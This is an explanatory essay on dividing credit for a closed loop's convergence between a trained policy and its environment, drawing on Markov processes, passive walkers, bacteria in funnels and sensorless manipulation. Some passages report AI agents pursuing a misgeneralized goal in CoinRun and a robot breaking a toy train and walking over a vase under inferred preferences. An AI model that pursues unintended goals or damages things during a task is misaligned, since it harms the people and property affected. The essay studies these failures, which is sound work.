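# How much of a closed loop's convergence is due to the policy, and how much to the environment

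## What does it mean for a trained policy and its environment to converge?

A closed loop is a system in which a policy and an environment act on each other in turn. The policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. In current research it is usually a trained neural network. The environment is everything outside the policy that affects what happens next. Many closed loops end in the same few states wherever they start, and researchers say that such systems converge. For example, a legged robot settles into a steady gait, or a simulated animal comes to rest at the exit of a maze. The policy, the environment, or both together may have caused the convergence, and watching it happen does not show which. Work on this problem comes from control theory, reinforcement learning (the training of policies by reward) and agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for exact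 definitions of terms such as *goal* and *optimization*.

### A thermostat as a closed loop

A thermostat in a heated room is a closed loop simple enough to describe in full. The state is the room's temperature, and the policy is to turn the heater on below 20 °C and off otherwise. Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors, the room loses a tenth of its temperature difference from the outside air every ten minutes, and the heater adds 2 degrees in the same time when it is on. A room at 10 °C loses half a degree and gains two over the next ten minutes, reaching 11.5 °C. It keeps warming until it passes 20 °C, and from then on stays between 18.5 and 20.5 °C. A room that starts at 30 °C cools into the same band. If someone opens a window for a while, the temperature drops, then returns to the band after the window is closed.

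In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto give the general form of the loop. At each time step, the agent (the learner and decision maker) receives the state and selects an action, and the environment responds with a new state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and joints. By the same rule, the heater is part of the thermostat's environment, and the policy is only the switching rule.

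Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. The closed loop moves from s to s′ with probability

P^π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

where the sum runs over all actions. Van Roy (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 02*, derives the formula by splitting the move according to the action behind it: take the chance of each action, multiply it by the chance of the move given that action, and add up. The derivation needs a policy that looks only at the current state. As a counterexample, he describes a traveller on a network of routes who never turns straight back. To predict that traveller's next stop, an observer has to know the previous one as well, and the formula holds again only if the previous stop counts as part of the state.

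### What an observer can recover

Policy and environment enter the formula as factors of a product, and the product is all that a record of states contains. Take a robot in a corridor that moves right in nine steps out of ten and left in the tenth. At least three mechanisms fit:

| Mechanism | Chance that the policy picks "right" | Chance of moving right after "right" | Chance of moving right after "left" | Closed loop moves right |
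|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful policy, slipping wheels | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Coin-flipping policy, sloping floor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mostly rightward policy, perfect wheels | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the middle row the floor does all the work, yet no quantity of recorded positions separates it from the other two.

Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, states as a proposition that one cannot in general recover the policy and the transition probabilities from the next-observation probabilities under a single policy, because different pairs can produce the same probabilities. His example is a video of a television that keeps changing channels, either because the set is broken or because somebody off camera is using the remote control. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*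 (2016) likewise warns that an analyst trying to reconstruct an expert's policy has little hope of success if they may adjust the transition model freely, because they can then explain any observed move by a local change to the environment.

Schur gets around this by comparing several viewers of the same television. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the television is probably the cause. If the rate differs between viewers, and viewers can affect the television only through their actions, then some of their actions must be affecting the channel. He proves that both factors can be recovered, up to the labels of the actions, if the policies vary enough and the transition effects are distinct enough. His proof relies on the policy varying while the environment stays fixed.

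A log of actions is of limited help in separating the policy's contribution from the environment's. It records which action the policy took and what followed, but if the policy always does the same thing in a given state, the log doesn't show what other actions would have led to. Engineers who trained the policy themselves can query the network and often rerun the simulator, so they can know both the policy and the environment's dynamics exactly. They still have to decide how much of the result to attribute to each, since it came from the product of the two.

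### Convergence is common

When both the policy and the environment are deterministic, each state has exactly one successor, so the closed loop is a function from states to states. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, uses this function to map where trained policies end up. If the number of states is finite, a trajectory must eventually revisit a state, and from then on it repeats. Every trajectory therefore ends in a cycle, which may be a single state that leads to itself. The cycle is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The argument assumes nothing about the policy except that it is deterministic, so an untrained network would also converge to some cycle.

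Randomness changes this only a little. Van Roy shows that a closed loop with a finite number of states always has at least one steady-state distribution, a set of long-run probabilities that stays the same from step to step. If there are several, the starting state can decide which of them describes the long run. A system with infinitely many states may have none. In Van Roy's example of a queue, the policy affects both where the system settles and whether it settles at all. Service can be slow or fast, and the policy switches to fast once the queue reaches a threshold. With thresholds of 0 and 10, the queue length settles into a steady distribution, with shorter queues for the threshold of 0. If the policy never switches to fast, customers arrive faster than the station serves them and the queue grows without limit.

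We therefore learn little from knowing only that a system converges, and more from knowing which states it ends in and how many starting states lead there. Dash measured both in an 8×8 grid where an agent has to walk to a given cell and is rewarded only on arrival. He trained twenty agents with the same method in the same grid, varying only the random seed, and then ran each from every possible start towards every possible goal. On average, 44 per cent of these runs succeeded within the time limit, but individual agents ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. Runs that never reached the goal ended in some other cell or in a loop. Since the grid and training method were identical, the spread must come from what each network had learned. However, the policy does not explain why agents stayed at the goal once they reached it, because Dash treats the goal as an absorbing state, which the system never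 leaves after entering.

*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the basin of a learned controller that balances a pendulum upright on a moving cart. In a simplified linear model, the controller kept the pendulum stable from 26,583 of 80,979 sampled starting conditions, about 33 per cent. The sampling spread outward from starts that had already passed an earlier check, so this percentage does not estimate the share of all possible starts. The result does show that the basin has an edge. Gravity works against the target in this system, since an upright pendulum falls over without correction.

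### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

Gravity can also help a system reach its target. Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (2020) allows for this. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way.

Flint's simplest physical example is a ball in a valley. The configurations are the ball's possible positions and velocities. The basin is all the places in the valley where one might put the ball down, and the target set is the bottom. From anywhere on the slopes, gravity pulls the ball down and friction drains its energy until it comes to rest. If something pushes the ball partway through its descent, it still ends at the bottom. The ball in the valley meets every clause of the definition, although nothing in the system observes or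 chooses anything. Flint notes that its robustness has limits, since a ball reshaped into a cube would not roll down.

Each clause of the test rules out some systems. Billiard balls in motion always come to rest, but if someone moves one of them, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one. Neither has a target set that survives perturbation. Water in a capped bottle stays inside, but it can end up in any state it could have started in, so it fails the test because its target set is no smaller than its basin.

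In a review of Flint's essay, the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy objects that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A system pushed to another point in its basin still converges, by the definition of a basin. Without the clause, the essay's definition describes an attractor from dynamical systems theory, and Flint acknowledges the similarity. Kosoy's objection is right about pushes that only move the ball. It doesn't cover a barrier across the slope, which changes the transition probabilities, unless the barrier's position already counts as part of the state.

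A rolling ball is a useful example for assigning credit because it clearly converges without a policy. Suppose we attach a policy whose actions have no effect on the ball. P(s′|s,a) is then the same for every action, and because the policy's probabilities add up to one, π drops out of the closed-loop formula. Some readers think a definition that includes the ball is too broad. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, reports that the field has no accepted formal definition and discusses attractors under the heading of "boring" optimization. The group still tends to accept them as optimizers, and reserves the word *agent* for the more interesting class.

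Flint's definition applies to the whole system and does not identify which part causes the convergence. A system can therefore meet it with a policy that is necessary, one that only helps, or one that does nothing. Flint intends this, and doubts that such systems can in general be split into an engine of optimization and an object that it works on. He grades them by how many kinds of perturbation they survive (a robot guarding the ball would add several) and by retargetability, meaning that a small change can move the target set while the system still converges.

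### Two questions about credit

Two questions follow for any closed loop that converges.

*Would the system have converged without this policy?* On the cold day, the thermostat is necessary, because the room sinks to 5 °C with the heater disconnected. If the outside air is at 20 °C instead, the room drifts to 20 °C from any starting temperature, whether or not the thermostat works. The policy and the final temperature are the same as before, but the policy is no longer needed to reach that temperature. It still affects the speed. From 10 °C, the thermostat brings the room above 20 °C in forty minutes, while an unheated room reaches only 13.4 °C in that time. Answering the question therefore requires a time limit. It also requires stating what replaces the policy, because even a heater that stays off is following a rule.

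The closed-loop formula multiplies the contributions of the policy and the environment, but it gives no rule for dividing the result between them. At 5 °C outdoors, a heater that is always on takes the room to 25 °C, and a thermostat wired to a dead heater leaves it at 5 °C. Keeping the room in the band around 20 °C requires both the thermostat's switching rule and a heater strong enough to reach that temperature.

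### Reading a goal off the final state

The answers matter because people often infer a trained agent's goal from the states it reaches. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how this inference can fail in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through generated levels. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it competently. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Success in the original levels was equally good evidence for the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end, because both were in the same place.

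Even when the coin is moved, a success rate can overstate how much a policy seeks it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The 3.63-point difference could plausibly come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The trained agent also sometimes jumped up and down at the end of a level with the coin within easy reach to its left.

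*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) formalises this inference. Its algorithm observes one state of a room in which a person, Alice, has been acting, and looks for the preferences that make this state most probable. It sums over all the paths Alice might have taken, using the room's transition probabilities. In the example, a fragile vase stands intact in the way of the shortest route. A person indifferent to vases would probably have broken it, so the intact vase is evidence that Alice cares. The carpet looks the same whether or not she minds walking on it, so the observed state is equally probable either way and doesn't reveal her preference. The method depends on knowing the environment's dynamics, and the paper notes that without them "it is hard to tell" whether humans created a given feature. *Formalising the intentional stance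 1* (2024) reports that most methods for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour share this dependence.

One of Shah and colleagues' test rooms contains a toy train that runs around a track by itself. Their algorithm assigned no value to the train's position, because Alice's preferences did not explain it. A simpler comparison method penalized every departure from the observed state, including the train's position, which was a product of the environment. The robot following this method immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

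The inference can also fail in the opposite direction. In another room, the vase stood far from any path Alice would sensibly take, so it would have survived whatever she wanted. The algorithm gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot walked over it. When the environment would have produced a state anyway, that state is not evidence of whether the agent wanted it or was indifferent to it.

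## How can an environment converge without help from the policy?

An environment can converge on its own if it brings different states together whatever the policy does. Suppose a circular canal has twelve cells with one boat in each, and a current carries every boat one cell clockwise per minute. No two boats ever meet, so someone who doesn't know where a boat started still has twelve possible positions to consider an hour later. If one cell contains a net that holds any boat drifting into it, all twelve boats are in the net within eleven minutes. The system now converges because the net merges states. A boat already in the net and a boat one cell before it will both be in the net a minute later. Friction, walls and absorbing states can merge states in a similar way.

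### Gravity and friction

The ball in Flint's valley needs friction as well as gravity to converge. Without friction, it would roll up the far slope to the height it started from, then back again, forever. A ball released higher up would always swing wider than one released lower down.

Near the bottom of the valley, the ball's position x and velocity v follow

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −kx − cv

where k depends on gravity and the valley's curvature, and c on friction. Consider a patch of possible starting conditions in the plane of positions and velocities. Its area grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the derivative of the first expression with respect to x plus the derivative of the second with respect to v. The sum is −c, so after time t the area is e^(−ct) times what it was. With c = 0 the patch can change its shape but never its area, and it cannot contract to a point. With c = 0.1 per second,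 a quarter of one per cent of the area remains after a minute.

A patch can shrink in area while stretching into a long, thin strip, so the shrinking area alone does not prove that the ball comes to rest. But friction also removes energy whenever the ball moves, and nothing replaces it, so the ball ends at the lowest point from every start. Gravity determines where that point is, while friction makes the different starts converge there.

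### Walking without a controller

A system that loses energy to friction and impacts can settle into a repeating motion if gravity keeps replacing that energy. In *Passive Dynamic Walking*, McGeer (1990) analysed and built a walking machine that does this. It has two stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. Small motors lift its feet clear of the ground, but gravity and inertia alone generate the gait. After McGeer launched it down a ramp by hand, its gait soon became regular, with a stride that depended on the ramp's steepness. On a slope of 2.5 per cent it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

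McGeer explains the convergence with a simpler object, a wagon wheel without its rim, which rolls from spoke to spoke. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel keeps only a fraction η of its speed. Let u be the square of the speed just after a strike. Between one strike and the next the wheel always descends by the same height, so gravity adds the same amount E to the squared speed. Just after the next strike it is

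u′ = η²(u + E)

Two wheels that start at different speeds gain the same amount E at each step, so the gap between their squared speeds shrinks by the factor η² per step. Both squared speeds approach u = η²E/(1 − η²), where gain and loss balance. For a wheel about as fast as McGeer's walker, η is about 0.86, based on his figures for the spokes and the distribution of mass. About 5 per cent of the initial gap remains after ten steps.

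The two-legged machine behaves much like the wheel. McGeer calculates that an error in its speed shrinks to 70 per cent with each step. He also describes an idealised walker whose feet act together as a continuous wheel and lose no energy at foot strike, and in which a change of speed never dies out. When he varied the feet of his model from points to sections of a full wheel, the share of a speed error that remained after each step rose from 20 to 100 per cent. Energy loss at foot strike therefore makes the speed converge, as friction does for the ball, and the slope sets the speed it converges to.

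A passive walker's basin of attraction is much narrower than the ball's. If someone stands the machine's legs upright and lets go, it falls over. The swinging leg can start at any speed from below zero to more than 150 per cent of its value in the steady gait, but many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the starting speed of the leg they stand on. McGeer adds that this is less demanding than it sounds, because people learn to start the machine by hand with little or no practice. He also calculated that a typical walker survives a horizontal push in mid-stride about a quarter as strong as the one that would topple a similar machine standing still with its legs locked. He writes that anything rougher would require active control.

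Later studies of a more abstract walker reached a similar conclusion. *How to Keep From Falling Forward* (Wisse, Schwab and colleagues, 2005) mapped the basin of attraction of the simplest walking model and concluded that the walker is stable but can handle only very small disturbances. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (2014) cites earlier work by Schwab and Wisse that found this basin to be small, thin and fractal-like. In a basin of that shape, the size of a disturbance does not reliably predict whether the walker recovers. McGeer had similarly noticed that ranges of push his walkers survived alternated with ranges they did not. He also warned against judging robustness by how quickly small errors die out, because a walker that recovers slowly from small errors may withstand a harder push than one that recovers fast.

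Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a later machine, a three-dimensional passive walker with knees and arms. It weighs 4.8 kilograms and walks down a 3.1-degree slope at about 0.51 metres per second. Gravity supplies power equal to the machine's weight times its rate of descent, which comes to 1.3 watts. This matches the consumption they report, which is consistent with gravity being the machine's energy source.

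Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, treat the passive walker as an agent without actuation, whose behaviour results from gravity, the slope and its mechanical construction. If the body counts as part of the environment, the walker has no policy and the environment accounts for the entire gait, although somebody had to choose a suitable body. McGeer found walking cycles over a wide range of foot sizes, leg masses and slopes, so his results do not support Zahedi and Ay's claim that any change to the mechanics or the slope stops the walking. He did find that a small amount of friction in the hip joint could eliminate the cycle, and that shifting the legs' centres of mass by a few millimetres had a noticeable effect.

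### Why the shape of a maze is not enough

A short proof shows that a maze with converging passages does not gather a random walker in the same way.

Take a maze of N cells in which every cell connects to every other by some route. At each step the walker chooses north, south, east or west with probability 1/4 each, and stays put if a wall blocks the move. If an open passage joins cells a and b, exactly one of the four moves leads from a to b, and exactly one leads back. Both transitions have probability 1/4. If no passage joins them, both have probability zero. For any two cells, then,

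P(b|a) = P(a|b)

Now suppose that the walker is equally likely to be in any of the N cells. One step later, the probability of finding it in cell b is

Σₐ (1/N) P(b|a) = (1/N) Σₐ P(a|b) = 1/N

The first equality uses the symmetry. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible next positions for a walker in b add up to one. The uniform distribution is therefore a steady state, and it is the only one because the walker can get from any cell to any other. In the long run the walker spends the same share of its time, 1/N, in every cell, wherever it starts and however the walls are arranged.

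In the long run, a walker under this movement rule spends as much time in a given dead end as at a given crossroads. It stays longer on each visit to a dead end, because three of its four moves fail, but it can enter from only one side. It leaves a crossroads immediately but can arrive from four sides, and the two effects cancel exactly. A walker that chooses only among open passages instead spends time in each cell in proportion to the number of passages leading from it, so it is at a given crossroads four times as often as at a given dead end. *Defining optimization* makes the related point that optimization can only be temporary in ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space.

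A walker that chooses east more often than west will accumulate on the eastern side. A walker can also become concentrated if it keeps its heading for many steps and, on meeting a wall, presses against it until it next picks a new heading. Pressing merges states, because a walker already at the wall and one arriving from the neighbouring cell end up in the same place with the same heading. The walker therefore spends extra time along walls. If it instead reverses direction on contact, each combination of cell and heading has only one predecessor, so no states merge and the walker again spends equal time in every cell.

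### A wall of funnels

Experiments with bacteria show how persistent motion and asymmetric walls can together concentrate a population. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. In open water without chemical gradients, a population should therefore spread out evenly. Galajda, Keymer and colleagues (2007), in *A Wall of Funnels Concentrates Swimming Bacteria*, put these bacteria in a chamber 400 micrometres square and divided it with a row of 13 funnels, each narrowing to a gap of 3.8 micrometres. The bacteria started evenly distributed, but after about an hour the side with the narrow openings held three times as many as the other.

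The experimenters explained the result by tracking 70 collisions. Bacteria approached the walls from all angles, but after contact nearly all swam along the surface. On the wide side of a funnel, a bacterium sliding along the slanted wall often reaches the gap and passes through. On the narrow side, the same walls lead it away from the gap, so it has to swim straight at the opening to cross. The experimenters estimated the chance of crossing at about two in three from the wide side and about one in eight from the narrow side, which predicts a density ratio of about 5. They suggest that rounded edges from the manufacturing process may explain why they measured only 3.

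The controls removed one factor at a time. Plastic beads, which drift but do not swim, stayed evenly distributed for 24 hours. A flat wall with gaps produced no difference between the two sides. Bacteria without a working chemical sense accumulated just as the others did, so attraction to chemicals or to other bacteria was not the cause.

In *Rectification of Swimming Bacteria and Self Driven Particle Systems*, Wan, Olson Reichhardt and colleagues (2007) reproduced the effect in a simulation of points that move straight for a fixed distance, turn at random and slide along any wall they meet. The density ratio reached 4.8 with runs of 200 micrometres. When the runs were only 0.01 micrometres long, the motion was effectively a random walk on the scale of the funnels and the effect vanished, as the proof for the maze suggests it should.

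Sliding is as important as the long runs. *Diffusive transport without detailed balance in motile bacteria* (2012) cites a theorem that an uneven distribution of this kind requires both an asymmetric wall and trajectories that look different when played backwards. A bacterium that hits a wall at an angle and then slides along it meets the second condition, because the reverse sequence hardly ever occurs. When simulations replace sliding with elastic collisions, the concentration disappears, even though the funnels and the long runs remain. *Active Matter on Asymmetric Substrates* (2011) found that the concentration becomes much stronger if particles align fully with the barriers.

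A bacterium without a chemical sense follows a blind policy, since its turns don't depend on where it is. Swimming is still necessary, because particles that only drift do not accumulate. The policy therefore contributes to the convergence, but it requires no knowledge of the chamber. The convergence is much weaker than the walker's. A ratio of three to one means that each bacterium spends about a quarter of its time on the less crowded side. Galajda and colleagues strengthened the effect by placing seven funnel walls in a row, and the density then rose exponentially from one end of the chip to the other.

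### Tilting a tray without sensors

A suitable sequence of actions can bring an object to a single position by making it slide along walls. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, showed this with a robot that tilts a tray holding a flat part. Their planner uses a simple model of sliding to construct a sequence of tilts that leaves the part in one known orientation, whatever its starting orientation. The robot has no sensor to locate the part. The planned sequences sometimes worked when the robot carried them out.

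The walls make this possible. When the tray tilts, a part that is far from the lower wall slides until it gets there, and a part already touching the wall may stay where it is. The same command therefore moves parts by different amounts depending on where they start, which brings their positions together. *Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey of robot perception, describes such actions as funnelling uncertainty about the state into a smaller region. Knowing which actions the robot has carried out, and what they do to the state, can be enough to learn about the state without sensing it. *Gaining Information Without Sensors* notes that this is counterintuitive.

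Erdmann and Mason's robot senses nothing while it runs, but its plan relies on knowledge of the part and the tray. In *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018) replaced the plan with random tilts. They drew 43 sequences of 50 tilts and, in simulation, applied each one to an Allen key from 10,000 random starting positions. They divided the possible positions and orientations into 64 boxes and measured how widely the keys were spread over them. In 29 of the 43 sequences, all 10,000 keys ended in the same box. On average, the spread was close to zero by the twentieth tilt. Erdmann and Mason's plan was faster, taking five tilts against eight for the fastest random sequence.

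Each sequence of tilts was random, but Mannam and colleagues replayed it identically from every start. Keys from different starts merged, and further tilts then moved them together. The tray had no fixed resting place independent of the tilts, so if each key had received its own random tilts, the keys would have finished against different walls. The tray makes the keys merge, while the sequence of tilts determines where they end up, so a planner is useful for reaching a particular final position.

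Mannam and colleagues identify contact with the walls as the main source of order. Uncertainty fell most with the first tilt, which moved keys from all over the tray to its edges. If a part's two coordinates and its angle can each take N values, such a tilt reduces the number of possible poses from about N³ to N². Uneven friction adds uncertainty by rotating the part as it slides. The fastest sequence still merged all the starting poses in 10 of 13 simulated trays where friction varied only slightly, but in none of the seven with medium or high variation.

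On a real robot, the spread of positions also tended to fall over 500 trials, though the measurements were noisy and the final spread was larger than in simulation. Before each trial, the robot shook the tray hard to randomise the key's position. Parts rebound when they hit a wall hard, which makes small differences in their starting positions grow. The same walls can therefore gather parts or scatter them, depending on how the robot moves the tray.

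### Absorbing states

The net in the canal is an absorbing state. In a system with finitely many states, one absorbing state guarantees convergence if the closed loop can reach it from every other state.

To see why, take the shortest route to the absorbing state from each other state, and let m be the length of the longest of these routes. From every state, the system has a positive chance of reaching the absorbing state within m steps. Let p be the smallest of these chances, which is above zero because there are finitely many states. The chance of avoiding absorption in any block of m steps is therefore at most 1 − p, whatever happened earlier. The chance of avoiding it for k blocks is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. This holds even if the policy doesn't prefer the absorbing state or can't detect it.

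A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, shows how much a random policy can achieve under these conditions. The walker starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 4, which is absorbing like the goals in Dash's grid. Moving left from cell 0 leaves the walker in place. A policy that always moves right reaches the goal in 4 steps. The random policy moves left or right with probability 1/2 each, so after n steps there are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of moves. The table shows how many leave the walker in each cell.

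| Steps | Sequences | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Arrived in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 128 | 35 | 34 | 20 | 14 | 25 |
| 8 | 256 | 69 | 55 | 48 | 20 | 64 |

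Each row follows from the one above. The number for cell 1 is the sum of the previous numbers for cells 0 and 2, since the walker can enter from either side. The number for cell 0 is the sum of the previous numbers for cells 0 and 1. Each sequence that has reached the goal becomes two at the next step, and both stay in the last column because either move leaves the walker at the goal.

The random policy thus arrives within 4 steps with probability 1/16, and within 8 steps with probability 64/256, or 1/4. These figures can also be used to express a policy's contribution in bits. Extending the table shows that the probability passes one half at step 15 and 99 per cent at step 78. By the argument above, with m = 4 and p = 1/16, the policy is certain to arrive eventually.

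The average arrival time follows from the time the walker needs to advance by one cell. Let dᵢ be the average number of steps from cell i to its first arrival in cell i + 1. From cell 0 each step succeeds with probability 1/2, so d₀ = 2. From any later cell the walker takes one step, and half the time it has then advanced. Otherwise it is in cell i − 1 and has to return to cell i before trying again. This gives

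dᵢ = 1 + ½(dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ), and therefore dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + 2

The four advances take 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps on average, for a total of 20. For a goal n cells away, the average total is n(n + 1). At a distance of 100 cells, the random policy needs 10,100 steps on average, while the policy that always moves right needs 100. Absorption makes both policies certain to reach the goal eventually, but only the policy that always moves right is likely to reach it within a few hundred steps.

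The goal must also remain reachable under the policy in use. In the same corridor, with the same absorbing goal, a policy that always moves left stays in cell 0 forever.

An absorbing state can also be a failure. *Predicting the mean first passage time (MFPT) to reach any state* examines a rimless wheel whose speed varies slightly from step to step even after it settles into a steady roll. Given enough time, this variation can bring the wheel to a permanent stop. The wheel therefore appears to converge to steady rolling over a few dozen steps, but may converge to standing still if observed for long enough.

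The random policy's success in the corridor depended on absorption at cell 4. If the walker can leave that cell, and a move to the right from there keeps it in place, the transitions are symmetric, as in the maze. The random policy then spends one fifth of its time in each cell in the long run, including the goal. The policy that always moves right still reaches cell 4 in four steps and stays there. Benchmarks that end an episode at the first success don't measure this difference, because both walkers count as having reached the goal.

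## Which substitute policy should the trained one be compared with?

To find out whether a system would converge without its policy, an experimenter has to replace the policy with something else. In the earlier five-cell corridor, with a limit of 4 steps, a trained policy that moves right in every cell always arrives in time. The table compares this policy with seven substitutes.

| Substitute | What it removes | Arrives within 4 steps | Trained policy's lead |
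|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | All action | Never | 100 points |
| Random | The choice of action | 1 run in 16 | 94 points |
| Untrained network | Learning | 1 network in 16 | 94 points |
| Frozen checkpoint | Later learning | 66 per cent of runs | 34 points |
| Best constant action | Any change of action | Always | 0 |
| Action replay | Reaction to the state | Always | 0 |
| Best blind policy | Reaction to the state | Always | 0 |

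The hypothetical checkpoint moves right with probability 0.9 in each cell, so it arrives with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. The trained policy is credited with all of the success in arriving when compared with the no-op policy, about a third when compared with the checkpoint, and none when compared with the best constant action, even though the trained policy and the corridor are the same in each comparison.

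### Removing the actions

A no-op policy takes no actions. If the trained policy does better, the environment does not produce the result by itself in the time allowed. If it does no better, its actions were unnecessary. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing still passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that handle customers' requests.

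A large lead over the no-op policy is weak evidence of skill. A walker that stands still never crosses the corridor, but one that moves at random eventually does. "Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If a robot arm's motors take forces as commands, sending zero lets the arm drop. If they take target angles, sending zero moves the arm to its zero position and holds it there, which may be useful.

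A random policy keeps acting but picks its actions by chance. If the trained policy beats it, the choice of actions matters, but that choice may not need to depend on the state. In the corridor, "always right" beats the random policy without using the state. The result also depends on which random policy is used. The one in the table draws left or right afresh at each step. If waiting were a third option, it would arrive in time in only 1 run in 81. If it drew a direction once and kept to it for four steps, it would arrive in half of all runs. Similarly, the random turns of the bacteria in the funnel chamber concentrated them only when the runs between turns were long.

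The time limit matters as much. The random policy's success rate in the corridor rises with the limit, while the no-op policy's stays at zero. A limit barely long enough for the trained policy therefore exaggerates its advantage over the random one. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) discusses tight limits in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The usual limits there are slightly longer than the longest training demonstration, by as few as fifteen steps in the group of long tasks. A policy that strays has little time to recover, so the paper doubles the limits.

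### Removing the learning

An untrained network has the same structure as the trained policy and also reacts to what it observes, but its weights are random. If the trained policy does better, the learned weights matter, but the comparison doesn't show what the network learned. A network that has learned to push right regardless of its input beats an untrained one by as much as a network that has learned to use its position.

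The random policy and the untrained network have the same score in the table, but they fail differently. Suppose randomly drawn weights assign "left" or "right" to each of the four cells before the goal, with equal and independent chances. One network in sixteen then moves right in all four cells and always succeeds. Each of the other fifteen has a cell where it turns left, and it never gets past that cell. The success rate across untrained networks therefore stays at 1/16 however long the run, while the random policy's approaches 1. If the networks tend to treat neighbouring cells alike, more than one in sixteen will succeed, up to half of them if they ignore their input. A single untrained network is therefore a poor baseline, and an experimenter needs to draw many. If a policy outputs probabilities and samples an action from them, small initial weights make those probabilities nearly equal,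 and the untrained network behaves much like a random policy.

A frozen checkpoint is already partly trained, so comparing it with the final policy shows only what the remaining training added, which is 34 points in the table. The comparison doesn't explain the checkpoint's own 66 per cent, which includes both earlier learning and whatever any policy that moves about would have achieved in the corridor. The experimenter can also widen or narrow the lead almost at will by picking an earlier or later checkpoint.

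### Removing the reaction

The best constant action is the single action that does best when the substitute repeats it throughout the run. Finding it requires trying the alternatives, so unlike the no-op policy, it already reflects some knowledge of the task. If the trained policy does better, that shows the action has to change during the run, but not that the changes have to depend on the state, because a fixed schedule might do just as well.

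If the heater can only be on or off, the thermostat beats every constant action, because neither setting alone keeps the room near 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors. But a heater with a dial can be set to add 1.5 degrees every ten minutes, which is exactly what the room loses in that time at 20 °C. The room then settles at exactly 20 °C from any starting temperature, and its temperature is steadier than under the thermostat. Giving the heater more settings therefore removes the thermostat's lead over the best constant action.

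Action replay repeats the trained policy's recorded actions regardless of the state. In a deterministic environment with the same starting state, the replay reproduces the original run whether or not the policy used the state to choose those actions. The comparison is informative only if something differs between the recording and the replay, such as the starting state, the weather or the outcome of chance events.

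Chance events alone can make a replay fail. Suppose a policy watches a coin land and then names the side that is up. It is always right, but its recorded answers would be right only half the time if replayed against new tosses. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from recorded data, defines a measure for such differences. It compares the distribution of recorded states and actions a given number of steps after some starting state with the distribution that results from carrying out the same actions without observing the states along the way. The recordings are "open-loop consistent" to within ε if the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. For recordings from the deterministic corridor, ε is zero.

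A replay that succeeds from a new start also doesn't prove that the actions alone caused the success. Suppose someone records the thermostat's switching in a room that starts at 10 °C, then replays it in a room that starts at 12 °C. Heat loss shrinks the difference between the two rooms by a tenth every ten minutes, so after four hours they are less than 0.2 degrees apart. The environment has merged the two starts, as the tray merged the Allen keys. But if the outdoor temperature is 3 °C during the replay instead of 5 °C, the room ends up about two degrees colder than in the recording, while a working thermostat would keep it between 18.3 and 20.3 °C.

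The best blind policy, meaning the best one that doesn't observe the state, is the hardest of these substitutes to beat, since no-op, constant, random and replayed actions are all blind. It never needs to be random, because a random blind policy's success rate is the average of the success rates of the action sequences it might draw, weighted by how often it draws each one, and at least one sequence must do as well as that average. A lead over the best blind policy shows that the trained policy uses information about the state, and a theorem relates the size of the lead to the amount of information.

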